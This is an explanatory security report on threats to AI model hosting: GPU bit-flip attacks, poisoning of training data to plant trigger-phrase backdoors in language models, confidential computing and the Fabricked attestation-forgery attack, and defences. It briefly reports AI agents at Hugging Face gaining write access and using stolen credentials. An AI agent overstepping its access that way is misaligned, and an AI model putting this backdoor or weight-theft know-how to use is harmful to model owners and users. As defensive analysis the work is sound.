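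In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to read a language model's weights and another program's encryption keys. They also changed one instruction in a library that models use for arithmetic, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed the same, so even a fingerprint of the weights in GPU memory would have matched. They also became root on the host with the IOMMU on, because the GPU has permission to write to some of the NVIDIA driver's data and the driver used that data without checking it.

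The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reach the host's memory only if the IOMMU is off. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* states that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled, which wrongly suggests that disabling it makes the attack harder. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports 1,171 bit flips for GeForge on the consumer RTX 3060 card and 202 on the A6000.

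ECC still protected against all of these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) reported one that works even with ECC on. Earlier attacks spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection, whereas GPUThor accesses the rows beside its target more often. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

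With so many flips, some fall in the same small block. ECC can repair one flip in a block and detect two, but three can look like a single error, and ECC then changes the block to another wrong value without raising an alarm. When ECC detects two flips, the GPU stops every program, but only after about 10 milliseconds. On an A6000 with ECC on and the IOMMU off, the researchers used that interval to become root on the host. With three flips in one block, they also became root with the IOMMU on.

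| Attack | GPUs with bit flips | ECC | IOMMU | Greatest effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined models |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | On or off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On or off; tested with ECC on only on the A6000 | Off for double flips, on or off for triple flips | Control of the host |

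In each case the attacker must already be able to run programs on the GPU. GPUThor's takeover also needs about four days to find suitable bit flips, although the final stage takes less than two minutes. Stopping the GPU is easier. The A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour under attack, and restoring a cloud GPU can take up to 20 minutes each time. An attacker who resumed after every repair could therefore keep it out of service for up to a quarter of the time.

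These attacks have not worked on the GPUs that run most of the largest models. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, and GPUThor found none on the A10, A30, L4, L40 or several other cards. Different memory or better built-in protection may explain this, and a stronger attack could still succeed. Today the attacks mainly threaten workstations and cheaper cloud servers. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that offered vulnerable cards with ECC off by default.

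NVIDIA now advises operators to keep ECC on, combine it with the IOMMU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, according to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions. NVIDIA says that a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. "Limit" is more accurate, because the triple-flip attack succeeded with the IOMMU on. But in the GPUThor tests, the researchers found only one usable triple flip on the A6000, compared with 26 usable double flips, so the IOMMU would still have removed most of the opportunities.

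Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues note that the GPU's count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a triple bit flip does not trigger the replacement of a faulty memory row. The problem lies in the memory chips, so a driver update cannot fully fix it. Operators who rent GPUs to strangers can avoid the known attacks by choosing GPU models on which nobody has produced bit flips.

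### Write access to training data

Before training, a company usually collects documents, removes unsuitable ones, converts the rest into numbers and stores the result. An intruder who can write to the storage host can add, delete or relabel examples. On a preprocessing host, the intruder can change the program that filters or converts the documents, so the model learns from altered copies even though the stored originals are unchanged.

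Poisoning training data from the host is more reliable than placing malicious pages on the public web, where an attacker has to hope that the company collects the pages and that its filters let them through. An intruder on the host can add examples after filtering and human review. They can also see the rest of the data and make the new examples resemble it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many malicious documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text,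 then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words) out of 260 billion. At four or five characters per token, the documents total about two megabytes of text, so an operator who monitors only the size of a dataset would be unlikely to notice them.

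The researchers chose gibberish output as the backdoor because they could measure it during training, but it is narrow and fairly harmless. They also tested fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant, by teaching Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of malicious examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a reviewer is more likely to find the bad examples.

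The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for every backdoor or for models much larger than 13 billion weights. In a separate test, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. A company that trains its model further after an intrusion may weaken a backdoor, but cannot assume the backdoor is gone.

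There appears to be no confirmed public case of an outside intruder poisoning a model's training data through a compromised host, though intruders have had the opportunity. In ShadowRay 2.0, they reached storage that held datasets, and in July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. Neither investigation reported altered training data. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such poisoning has never happened, because a backdoored model behaves normally in ordinary tests and few companies would know what trigger to look for.

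### Checks on data and on running models

A company can sign a dataset to detect later changes. It hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key stored on another machine. The training system checks the signature and the files before using them. The signature shows only that the files have not changed since the company signed them, so bad examples already in the dataset pass the check. The company also has to sign the preprocessed data, because a signature on the original documents does not cover changes a compromised host makes during preprocessing.

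Write-once storage, which protects backups from ransomware, also preserves a clean copy of a dataset for comparison after an intrusion. But an intruder who can change a training job's settings may point the job to a different file, and the storage does not protect data the training host has already loaded into memory.

Repeated checks can find changes made after loading if they cover the copy in use. Checking the weight file every hour would not detect Eclypsium's attack, so the operator has to calculate the fingerprint from the weights in GPU memory. Even then, a check that runs every ten minutes has only about a one-in-ten chance of catching a change that an intruder reverses after one minute. An intruder with root access on the host may also falsify the result, as REF3364 did with GPU readings.

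| Measure | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint at loading | A changed weight file | Changes in memory after loading |
| Repeated fingerprint of weights in GPU memory | Changes that remain until the next check | Brief changes, altered program code, false results from a compromised host |
| Signed dataset | Changes after signing | Bad data already present, misuse of a stolen signing key |
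| Write-once storage | Changes to stored files | Bad data written earlier, a job directed to other files, changes in memory |
| Comparison with a second server | Wrong answers from one altered server | Faults that both servers share, including poisoned training data |

Comparing answers can reveal tampering that fingerprints miss, including GPUBreach's altered library and the changes to answers in transit that Replicate's flaw made possible. A fixed set of test questions would detect a ruined model, but probably not one that is wrong only about Taiwan. The operator can do better by sending a random sample of users' real questions to a second server that loaded its own copy of the weights and has a different administrator account. If the operator compares 1% of questions and an intruder has altered the answers to 200, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one altered answer.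 The second server should use the same software and settings, because small differences in arithmetic can also change an answer.

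## When the host operator is not trusted: confidential computing and the Fabricked attack

Patches, safe settings and monitoring protect a host from intruders and other tenants, but not from the company that runs it, whose administrators can undo them all. Confidential computing aims to keep those administrators out of a guest's memory by relying on the processor, instead of the host's software, to protect it. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets a host operator defeat this protection on AMD server processors and make a tampered machine pass its checks.

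### Why hardening does not restrain the operator

Encrypting the weights before uploading them to a cloud provider does not protect them while the model is running, because the serving software has to decrypt them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for AI models, according to the design guide *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025). On an ordinary virtual machine, a provider employee who controls the hypervisor can therefore copy the decrypted weights from memory.

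Patches and strict settings do not remove the hypervisor's access to guest memory, because that access is part of the design. An intruder who becomes root on the host gains the operator's powers, so a design that keeps out the operator should also keep out most intruders.

Providers restrict their own staff through approvals, separation of duties and logs, but customers can rarely check these controls. Amazon goes further with its Nitro System, server hardware that is meant to prevent its employees from reaching customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified this. Customers still have to trust Amazon, which designs and runs the hardware.

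### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

In late 2025, the same problem led to a public argument about Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers, so their data centres hold copies of its weights. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its own rules.

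Those rules were in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic harm. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic committed to protecting certain models from most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that an executive at a cloud provider could give such a team unlimited physical access to the servers running Claude. A competent team could then extract the weights, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was not protected against a type of attacker the standard covers.

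The dispute was over who counted as an "insider". The standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Habryka took "insider" to mean an employee of Anthropic or at most a contractor, so he counted a cloud provider's staff as outsiders, whom the standard did cover.

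Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment and had made no exception for clouds. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the objection. A colleague, whom Habryka calls Holden, wrote that the policy did not cover this threat. He took "insiders" to mean people with authorised access, including those at partner companies, and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. The replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere without requiring it to stop the provider's most privileged staff.

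Holden's explanation did not quite fit the footnote, because he had in mind people authorised to access the weights and the footnote referred to anyone with access to the systems that process them. He said he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way. Habryka answered that many data-centre managers can access the machines without being authorised to see the weights. On Holden's narrower reading, these managers would not count as sophisticated insiders, so the exclusion would not apply to them.

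Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Holden thought that Anthropic's own staff outnumbered the outsiders it covered. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Habryka suggested naming the major cloud providers as an exception, or at least defining "insider".

Habryka's reading of "insider" is more natural, since the policy's list of attackers mentions "internal employees" and never says that a partner's staff count as insiders. But a breach of the policy also requires that the espionage team would succeed, which nobody in the discussion demonstrated. One commenter cited an outside review that found no gaps in Nitro's barriers against Amazon's staff. A reply pointed to the long history of successful attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware.

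Habryka also inferred from the design guide that Anthropic's data centres did not yet meet the guide's recommendations. The guide is weak evidence for this, because it recommends good design and does not describe what any particular provider has installed. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, and he did not claim that anyone had tried.

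The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Protection against the best-resourced attackers is therefore a goal that depends partly on other companies.

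### Confidential inference step by step

Confidential inference means running a model on someone else's hardware without letting that party read the weights or the users' questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the general design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined how NVIDIA's GPUs carry out their part of it. A typical system works as follows:

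1. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads them. The key stays in a separate key service.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that exists only for that guest, so the hypervisor sees scrambled data.
3. The provider assigns a GPU to the guest and switches it to confidential mode. The GPU and the driver in the guest agree on secret keys and use them to protect the data that passes between them.
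4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. It contains fingerprints of the software that started, with a signature that the host cannot produce, because the signing key depends on a secret inside the chip.
5. The key service compares the fingerprints with those of the software the owner has approved. If they match, it releases the key to the guest.
6. The guest decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them over. The GPU decrypts them and starts work.

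Some accelerators could receive the key directly, which would remove the need for a confidential virtual machine. The data would stay encrypted until it reached the accelerator, and the host's software would only pass it along.

The owner no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, but still has to trust the chip makers, the approved software and whoever runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that providers keep administration tools that can change security policies. If the provider also runs the key service, an employee with those tools might be able to loosen the rule for releasing the key, so an owner who distrusts the provider should host the key service elsewhere.

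The weights are still unencrypted in GPU memory at the end of this process. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls who may read that memory but does not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow.

### What confidential computing leaves out

The host can still switch the service off, and Gu and colleagues state that the GPU's confidential mode does not prevent this. The owner therefore still needs a backup of the weights. The backup needs its own protection, because copying the weights from a badly protected backup would be easier than attacking the confidential guest.

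Memory encryption also does not stop an intruder who enters the guest through a flaw in the serving software. Attestation would still succeed because the guest did start the approved software. Limits on outgoing data could slow any theft.

Information can also leak through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a chip is doing, such as timing or electromagnetic signals. Gu and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind on NVIDIA GPUs. Most depend on the attacker and the victim sharing a GPU, so giving each guest its own GPU prevents many of them.

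The GPU's threat model, the list of attackers its protection should withstand, includes someone who watches the connection between the processor and GPU or pulls the GPU out of the server. It excludes someone who opens the chip's packaging and probes the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Confidential computing also slows the service. Jain and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the added delay at about 10% to 20%. The delay should vary with the workload, because the system has to encrypt data moving between the processor and the GPU. A model that stays in GPU memory and exchanges only short texts should lose less time than one that constantly moves data in and out.

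### An independent look at NVIDIA's confidential mode

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA publishes overviews and some of the driver's code, but most of the system is closed, so the researchers first had to work out how it operates. They recorded what the driver sent to the GPU and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. In a conference talk and in the patents, NVIDIA names different parts of the GPU as responsible for attestation. Gu and colleagues say this makes no difference to security, since both parts are inside the protected area.

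The design's complexity is a bigger concern. NVIDIA wanted existing programs to run unchanged, so it added protection to several older routes between processor and GPU, each with its own data format and transfer method. More routes give an attacker more places to look for a mistake. The team tested whether data on the different routes stayed protected and reported its security findings to NVIDIA.

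The study also found that the GPU cannot provide this protection without a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That virtual machine holds the sensitive data before sending it to the GPU, and has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

On their test server, confidential mode worked with only one of the eight GPUs at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 140 gigabytes of weights would not have fitted. NVIDIA has since added support for confidential mode across several GPUs, but the team's server did not offer it, so they could discuss it only in theory. The study therefore provides little evidence about the large multi-GPU systems that run the most valuable models.

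### Fabricked: a protection table that stays empty

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, SEV-SNP, relies on a small secure processor inside the main chip. This processor runs only software that AMD has signed. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026, USENIX Security) showed how to deceive it.

An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips linked by Infinity Fabric, which directs each memory request to main memory or to a device. Infinity Fabric's settings depend on the server's hardware, so the motherboard's firmware completes them every time the machine starts. SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider can replace it.

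The secure processor sets up a protection table in main memory, called the reverse map table, that records the access rules for each 4-kilobyte page. Once the table is in place, the hardware checks memory accesses against it and stops the hypervisor from changing a confidential guest's memory. The table's own pages also have entries in it, so the same checks protect the table.

After the firmware has configured memory routing, it should have the settings locked. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious firmware can leave them unlocked and that SEV-SNP still starts. The attacker can then divert the secure processor's writes so that they never reach the table. The secure processor does not detect this and reports that it set up the protection successfully. The table keeps the hypervisor's earlier entries, which can include permission for the hypervisor to change the table later.

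Controlling the table let the researchers read and write anywhere in the victim's memory. The memory was still encrypted, but they could switch a running guest into debug mode, a developer feature that lets the hypervisor obtain decrypted memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, they could do this after attestation and without the guest noticing. The host could therefore turn debug mode on after a customer had checked that it was off and released the key. CVE-2024-0132 and PwnEscape had a similar gap between checking something and using it.

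### Why the attack could forge attestation

Attestation failed because it depends on the same table. The secure processor keeps records about each guest in main memory, and the table is supposed to stop the hypervisor from changing them. If an attacker can alter those records, a report can describe approved software when the guest is running something else. The report's signature would still be valid, since it confirms only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, not that the records were accurate.

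A dishonest provider could use this against confidential inference. It would start a guest whose software copies the weights to the provider's disk, then present a report that describes the owner's approved software. The key service would find the expected fingerprints and release the key. Schlüter and colleagues forged the kind of report the key service would rely on, but did not use it to steal an AI model.

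Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time. It needs no physical access and no code inside the victim's guest, but the attacker must control both the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware. Customers pay for confidential virtual machines to be safe from someone with that access. A reader commenting on the article objected that such an attacker leaves the customer with worse problems, but that applies to ordinary virtual machines.

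The researchers tested one processor, a 16-core EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They had no suitable motherboard for the older Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors. They also avoided rented cloud servers, because providers restrict firmware changes and faulty firmware could have ruined the machine. No public test therefore shows the attack working at a cloud provider.

Schlüter and colleagues have not shown that Intel's processors are safe either. They chose AMD partly because it publishes documentation and some source code, whereas Intel's equivalent check is secret and undocumented. AMD's openness made the flaw easier to find, so the lack of a matching result for Intel is only weak evidence that its processors are safe.

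### AMD's fix and how customers can check it

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD published its advisory, AMD-SB-3034, in April 2026 and assigned the flaw CVE-2025-54510. It has released firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, so it evidently considers all three generations vulnerable.

Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the update, which is sensible if they fear intruders. Customers who distrust the provider need stronger evidence than its answer. AMD's attestation reports include the version of the secure processor's firmware, and the signing key depends on that version, so the key service can refuse any machine with firmware older than the fix. An owner who set up attestation before April 2026 and never raised the minimum version may still be accepting vulnerable hosts.

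Fabricked is one of several attacks on SEV-SNP that became public in 2026. Like Fabricked, *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) interferes with the routing of the secure processor's memory requests, but it makes the processor write values the attacker chose. Giersfeld and colleagues reported this to AMD in September 2025, and the details became public on 12 May 2026. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that a host can undermine a guest's integrity if simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once, is on. The host operator controls that setting, so the customer has to insist that it is off and check this during attestation.

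AMD has also had to fix two flaws named Mior and Skyfall. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), AMD listed the first updates on 12 August, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior only in December. Customers then have to wait for the server maker to release its own version and for the provider to install it.

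### Attacks that need physical access

TEE.fail, which academic researchers disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access to the server. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same value, and these repetitions helped the researchers recover secret keys, including keys for signing attestation reports. Fabricked gets a genuine chip to sign false information, whereas an attacker with one of these signing keys can sign false reports without the chip.

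The Hacker News describes DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, as another hardware attack. It silently drops writes to the server's memory and works against both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, TDX. Fabricked also drops writes, but by changing the processor's routing settings.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access to the server | Intel and AMD |
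| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host, with simultaneous multithreading on | AMD |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the firmware and hypervisor | AMD |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Access to the server's hardware | Intel and AMD |

A software attack is usually easier to repeat than a physical one, because an operator can install malicious firmware on many servers remotely, while someone with a memory device has to visit each machine. This difference matters less for stealing weights, because every server that runs a complete copy of the model holds all its weights, so the thief needs to succeed only once. Guards, cameras and locked racks make that visit harder for an outsider or a lone employee, but the provider controls them, so they cannot stop its management.

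### How much protection is left

These results could mean that the guarantee is weak. Fabricked, BreakFAST, StackWarp, Mior, Skyfall and DDRop all affect SEV-SNP and became public in 2026. Fabricked was disclosed about eight months after it was first reported to AMD, and BreakFAST after more than seven. Customers who relied on attestation during that time had no public warning that a host could forge its reports. Forged reports would also look normal in customers' logs, so customers cannot easily find out afterwards whether anyone used the flaw.

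The other reading is that a patched system still stops most people who might try to read a confidential guest's memory. An employee who copies that memory from the host gets encrypted data. To use Fabricked, the employee would have to find a host whose processor lacks AMD's fix, then replace the firmware and restart the host without colleagues noticing. An intruder who took over the host through Januscape could read ordinary guests' memory immediately, but would need a second flaw to read a confidential guest's.

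The second reading is more convincing when the attacker is an ordinary intruder or an individual employee. Nobody has measured how many real thefts confidential computing prevents, but it clearly makes the attacker's work harder. Most of its known software flaws can be closed with fixes or settings. Confidential computing would not stop attackers who rely on stolen credentials, as the agents at Hugging Face mostly did, if those credentials also gave access to the key service or to a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

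The repeated breaks matter more when the provider's management has decided to steal a model. Such a provider controls the firmware, has physical access to every server and can wait for the next flaw. It can also keep a few machines unpatched, although a strict key service would refuse to send them a key. This is the attacker in Habryka's argument. Confidential computing makes theft by such a provider slower and riskier but cannot rule it out. An owner that considers this threat realistic has a good reason to keep its most valuable weights on servers it controls.

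### CloakLM: scrambling the layout of the weights

Jain and colleagues, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose a different defence that needs no special hardware. Serving software usually stores weights in large continuous blocks of GPU memory and reads them in a regular order. An attacker who copies the raw memory, or records the traffic between processor and GPU, can use this order to work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model.

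Their program, CloakLM, removes the order in three ways. It shapes the traffic between processor and GPU to leave less capacity for copying data out. It also shuffles weights within and between layers, and it scatters the memory pages that hold them across the GPU. The serving software works as before because it keeps a map of the real positions. An attacker without the map gets the correct bytes, but in the wrong order.

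Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM with LLaMA and Qwen, two families of models with publicly available weights. They report nearly normal speed and strong resistance to copying GPU memory and spying on the connection. These are the developers' own tests, and their stated aim is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The weights are not encrypted, so a patient attacker might be able to put some of them back in order. This would probably be easiest with a model fine-tuned from a public one, because the attacker could match the pieces against the public version.

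CloakLM would help most against someone who can reach the GPU's memory or its connections but not the serving software, such as another tenant on the same network of GPUs. On a confidential machine, where the GPU holds the weights unencrypted, it could also make a stolen copy of the GPU's memory harder to use. On an ordinary virtual machine, it does not stop the host's operator. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, because such attackers can read the map and undo the scrambling.

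## What the cases share, where they differ, and which defences have evidence

Attackers who harmed real victims mostly used open control pages, old flaws and stolen credentials. Subtler attacks, such as secretly changing a running model, are known only from demonstrations. In the table, "real attack" means that intruders used the method against someone, "production" means that researchers showed the weakness on live systems, and "laboratory" includes hacking contests.

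| Case | Cause | Boundary crossed | Asset reached | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2024–2025 | Flaw | Container to host | Other tenants' models, data and prompts | Theft or alteration possible | Production (2024 flaw); laboratory (NVIDIAScape) |
| Copy Fail and Dirty Frag | Flaw | Container to host | Everything on the host | Takeover | Real attack (Copy Fail, limited; no AI service named) |
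| Hugging Face, 2024 | Setting | Container to cluster; build to shared registry | Customers' models and applications | Theft or replacement possible | Production |
| Replicate, 2024 | Setting | Container to internal network | Customers' prompts and results | Disclosure or altered answers possible | Production |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Flaw, then settings | Uploaded dataset to worker, then to clusters | Source code, credentials, five datasets | Theft | Real attack |
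| Januscape | Flaw | Guest to host | Every guest on the host | Crash shown, takeover claimed | Laboratory |
| PwnEscape | Flaw | Guest to host | Host memory | Disclosure, takeover | Production (memory leak); laboratory (takeover) |
| Ray clusters, including REF3364 | Setting | Internet to cluster | Computing time, passwords | Mining, theft, stopped jobs | Real attack |
| DCGM Exporter | Setting and flaw | Internet to monitoring page | Hardware readings | Disclosure, loss of monitoring | Production (exposure only) |
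| ENCFORGE | Flaw, then setting | Container to host | Model files and training data | Encryption | Real attack (one session, possibly on a decoy) |
| ESXi ransomware | Flaw | Staff directory or guest to host | Every guest's disk | Encryption | Real attack (no AI service named) |
| Eclypsium's altered model | Setting, apparently | BMC or DPU to host memory | Weights in memory | Wrong answers | Laboratory |
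| GPU bit flips, GPUHammer to GPUThor | Design limit | One GPU program to another, or to the host | Weights, later the whole host | Ruined model, takeover | Laboratory |
| Poisoned training data | Not tested; assumes write access | None tested | Training data | Hidden behaviour | Laboratory |
| Cloud staff and ordinary guests | Design limit | Host to guest | Weights and prompts in memory | Theft possible | No known case |
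| Fabricked | Flaw | Host to confidential guest | Guest memory, attestation reports | Theft or alteration possible | Laboratory |

### Harms with and without known victims

Intruders have stolen computing time, passwords, source code and datasets. They have also stopped legitimate jobs and encrypted the disks of virtual machines. But none of these cases has been confirmed to involve theft of a private model's weights, changes to a customer's running model or poisoning of its training data.

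Part of the reason is probably that attackers can make money from a hijacked GPU server from the first hour, whereas a stolen model is useful only to someone who can run or sell it. Owners can also notice ransomware from the ransom demand and mining from the electricity it uses, but a theft of weights is harder to notice because the original model keeps working. The public record therefore probably misses more thefts of weights than cases of mining.

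In two cases, ShadowRay 2.0 and the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the intruders had much of the access needed to steal or alter models. They had other goals, which probably limited the damage at least as much as the defences did.

Criminals have used virtual machine escapes from VMware ESXi, but there are no confirmed attacks using the two Linux escapes.

### How often a setting was enough

In three cases (Hugging Face in 2024, Replicate and the Ray clusters), insecure settings alone gave access to customers' data or computing time. The open DCGM Exporter pages are a fourth case if exposing hardware readings counts as harm. None of these attacks needed a memory error or an escape from a container.

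More often, a setting determined how far a software flaw reached. Nine cases in the table involve a software flaw, and in seven of them the operator could have blocked or limited the attack through configuration. For example, the attacker using ENCFORGE got from Langflow to the host because someone had mounted the Docker socket in the container. Disabling one kernel module protected a host from Copy Fail.

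Arnold told Ubuntu users that Januscape does not affect them if their cloud provider forbids nested virtualization. Red Hat says that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 offers nested virtualization only as a preview and leaves it off by default. A host running this old system could therefore be safer from Januscape than one with a newer kernel that turns the feature on.

PwnEscape and Fabricked are the two exceptions. A model server needs a network connection, so no ordinary setting blocks the route PwnEscape uses. In Fabricked, the attacker is the host operator, who controls the settings.

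The dangerous setting was often the default. Ray shipped without a login, NVIDIA's exporter served debugging pages, and recent Linux kernels enable nested virtualization. Safer defaults would protect operators who never read the security advice.

These counts are only a rough guide. Grouping the cases differently would change them, and the cases are not a random sample of attacks because researchers choose what to investigate.

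### Defences, from the strongest evidence to the weakest

**Restricting access to management interfaces** is the defence with the best evidence. The ShadowRay groups, REF3364 and ENCFORGE's operator all entered through a service that anyone on the internet could reach, and a firewall would have blocked each of them. During a real attack, such a restriction kept the agents out of Hugging Face's main database. It is cheap, but it does not stop a tenant who is allowed to run code on the host, or a malicious file that the service accepts.

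**Patching** has strong evidence as a defence against known flaws. The Langflow server was still vulnerable more than a year after CISA's warning, and in OVHcloud's test the Januscape exploit crashed an unpatched host but not a patched one. But patches can be incomplete or late. The first fixes for the NVIDIA toolkit and KVM left related holes, and attackers probably had an ESXi escape tool before Broadcom released its patch.

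Linux kernel vulnerabilities are also too numerous for any operator to study each one, so the practical answer is to update every host routinely. Cybernews quotes the security company Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 published since the start of 2026. Tenants cannot update the hosts themselves, and according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, nothing inside a guest can fix PwnEscape, and AWS lists kernel versions from 4.4 to 6.18 as affected.

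There is good evidence for **reducing privileges**, some of it from a single attack on Hugging Face. The agents did not get past the node's limited cloud permissions, but one account with unrestricted rights gave them control of at least one cluster.

This defence can work against flaws nobody knows about yet, as a kernel flaw from 2026 shows. An AI system from XBOW found CVE-2026-72018 in network code that few people had reviewed, because for years it could run only on IBM mainframes. Recent kernels made the code reachable on ordinary machines. Cybernews reports that an attacker needs the capability to administer the network, which many privileged containers have. If an operator had already removed that capability from a container, code running in it could not have exploited the flaw.

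**A separate kernel for each tenant** has moderate evidence. The argument for it is sound, but E2B's report that separate kernels stopped Copy Fail is a vendor's claim about its own product. Separate kernels usually force an attacker to find another flaw, but the Januscape, PwnEscape and ESXi cases show that such flaws exist.

**Single-tenant hosts** have the least direct evidence, although an attacker who escapes on one has no other tenants to reach there. Google Cloud lists dedicated groups of machines among the controls for companies that serve several tenants, but does not measure their effect. A dedicated host would not have helped the owners of the hijacked Ray clusters, because the intruders came from the internet. Single-tenant hosts mainly address attacks that researchers have demonstrated rather than those with known victims.

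### Five sandbox products compared

*AI Code Sandboxes*, a May 2026 preprint, gives more detail on separate kernels and patching. George Andronchik and Pavel Lokhmakov compared five products for running untrusted code. They installed them on one physical server with default settings, then tested how much of the host each one used and revealed. They also checked which extra Linux restrictions an operator could add. They relied on public records for known flaws, patch delays and fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs).

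| Product and isolation method | Different system calls made to the host | Host details leaked, of 28 checks | Published escape flaws in the engine, 24 months | Age of the engine version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis: microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 1 | 1 | Over 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted: microVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 | 2 | 399 days |
| microsandbox: microVM (libkrun) | 25 | 0 | None published | Updated every one to three months |
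| gVisor: its own kernel in software | 41 | 2 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona: ordinary container (runc) | 62 | 10 | 4 | Current |

The "engine" is the underlying program that isolates the code. The researchers observed the system calls while each product repeatedly ran a small data-analysis program. MicroVMs made the fewest, which supports the claim that they expose less of the host's kernel.

The researchers also tried 14 routes that past attacks on Linux have used. They could reach 12 in Arrakis, 11 each in Daytona and microsandbox, seven in E2B and five in gVisor. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but Arrakis is not necessarily weaker than Daytona. A reachable route may not be exploitable, and it normally leads to the guest's own kernel in a microVM such as Arrakis, but to the host's kernel in a container such as Daytona.

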